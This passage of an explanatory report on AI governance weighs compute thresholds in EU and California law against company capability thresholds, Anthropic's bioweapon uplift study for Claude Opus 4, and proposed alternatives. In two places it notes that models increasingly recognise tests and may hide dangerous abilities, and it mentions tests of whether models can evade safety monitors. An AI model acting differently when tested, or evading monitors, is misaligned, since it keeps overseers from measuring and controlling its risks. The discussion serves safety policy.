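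Rules based on breadth, however, can miss dangerous narrow models. A model that designs proteins may produce no text, speech or pictures, and so fall outside both the European chapter and California's definition. The 2023 order dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold ended when Trump revoked the order.

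### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies look directly for dangerous abilities. In a frontier safety framework, a developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model too risky to release, or to keep developing, without extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as capabilities whose risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and the table summarises wording from 2025.

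| Company and framework | Dangers it covers | One of its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Weapons of mass destruction; AI research | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
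| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; loss of control | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

A jagged model can cross one of these thresholds while remaining weak at most other things. GPT-6 Astra was weak at automating business processes, for example, but OpenAI slowed its release because of its possible hacking ability, which an average over all its abilities would have hidden. OpenAI's framework also has two levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, since thieves or the company's own staff could misuse an unreleased model.

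### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows how a threshold works in practice. It concerned the first threshold in the table, which covers help for people with basic technical training. The usual test measures how much a model adds to what such people could do anyway by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

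According to Anthropic's system card for the model, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources. Another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a list of the necessary steps, and the averages were 25% without the model and 63% with it. The ratio, which researchers call uplift, was

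63 / 25 ≈ 2.5.

Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant extra risk, and that 2.8 or less would mean minimal extra risk. The result was just under the lower figure. But each group had only about ten people, and each average had a margin of 13 points. Moving both averages by half that margin can give an uplift anywhere from 1.8 to 3.8. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

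These safeguards had two parts, and most users would not have noticed either. Separate programs called classifiers, trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, checked conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also tightened its internal security to make the model's parameters harder to steal, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

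The test probably overstated the danger in one respect, because it measured written plans, and someone with a good plan could still fail in the laboratory. More seriously, it becomes less informative as models improve, since a company then has to rule out a higher threshold with tests that its models already pass. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* supports Anthropic's decision to release that model under the same level of safeguards, but argues that the process was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous abilities.

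### A threshold that no single model has to cross

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met its threshold for AI research, the doubled pace of progress that Cotra wrote about. It based this judgment on the speed of its research and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

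That is reasonable for safety, since a company that waits for proof may act too late, but it makes the threshold a poor event to forecast. Someone who had predicted that "Anthropic's AI research threshold will be met by the end of 2026" would have been right according to the prospectus but wrong, so far, according to the system card, so the resolution criteria would have to name the document.

### Does 10²⁶ operations still identify the frontier?

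On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by another Anthropic co-founder that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training.

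California's definition also counts that later work, so these models do not appear to be frontier models in the legal sense, even though some were among the best in the world when they came out. If one of them took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the European Union would presume that it posed a systemic risk, but California would not call it a frontier model.

Anthropic probably remains covered. Kaplan wrote "most", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the company's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model makes its developer a frontier developer in California, and the duty to publish a safety framework applies to the company. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company could legally skip the report for an equally strong model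 below the threshold.

Better algorithms will make the problem worse. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, an ability that now takes C₀ operations will fall below a threshold T after

ln(C₀ / T) / ln g years.

Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The formula gives these waits before a model of that strength would fall below each legal line:

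| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Below 10²⁶ (California) | Below 10²⁵ (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 1.0 year | 3.1 years |
| By a factor of 6 | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore gains only one or two years. backslashN is more pessimistic about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large data centres, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov thinks whether they would be enough depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He estimates that recent improvements reduce the requirement about threefold, so a model like Fable 5 would still need around 10²⁶ operations.

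### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Researchers were arguing about these thresholds well before Kaplan's disclosure. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the models that matter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that computation is a crude measure but defended it as a first filter. They argued that crossing the threshold should prompt closer scrutiny, and that other evidence should decide which safeguards a model needs.

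A filter based on computation has two advantages over tests of ability. A company knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts, but can't test a model until it exists. A model also cannot change the number of operations used to train it by behaving differently when it recognises a test. The Commission's AI Office considered using benchmarks to classify general-purpose models but judged them "too immature", according to a law firm's summary, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission calls computation an imperfect measure of generality and says it may change its approach.

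Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that 10²⁶ no longer separates frontier models from the rest. They are weaker evidence against the European threshold, which is ten times lower. The Commission can also adjust that threshold, or bypass it by designating a model directly. Under California's law, a state agency is to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the 10²⁶ threshold is an obvious subject for the first review.

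### Proposed alternatives

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text before reinforcement learning. No company's model would be allowed to go below the agreed level until the company could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan replied with figures for OpenAI's own models, which Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

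| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The first three models differ mainly in their training after pretraining, which loss does not measure. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. This objection applies less to compute thresholds that count both stages, as in California.

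Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that companies measure loss on different data and that the models' scores come from different test set-ups, which weakens the comparison. Neither problem affects the main point much, because three OpenAI models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points. Loss can also mislead in the other direction. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable acceleration in measured capabilities.

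Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures are closer to the dangers than a count of operations is. But a regulator could obtain most of them only after a model exists and only with the company's cooperation, so they would work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

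In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change. They would regulate companies rather than models, and choose which companies to cover by measures such as spending on AI research. A company could then not escape its duties by training a strong model with less computation. The American state laws partly take this approach with their revenue test, but revenue is a weak substitute for research spending. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the strongest models without counting as a large frontier developer.
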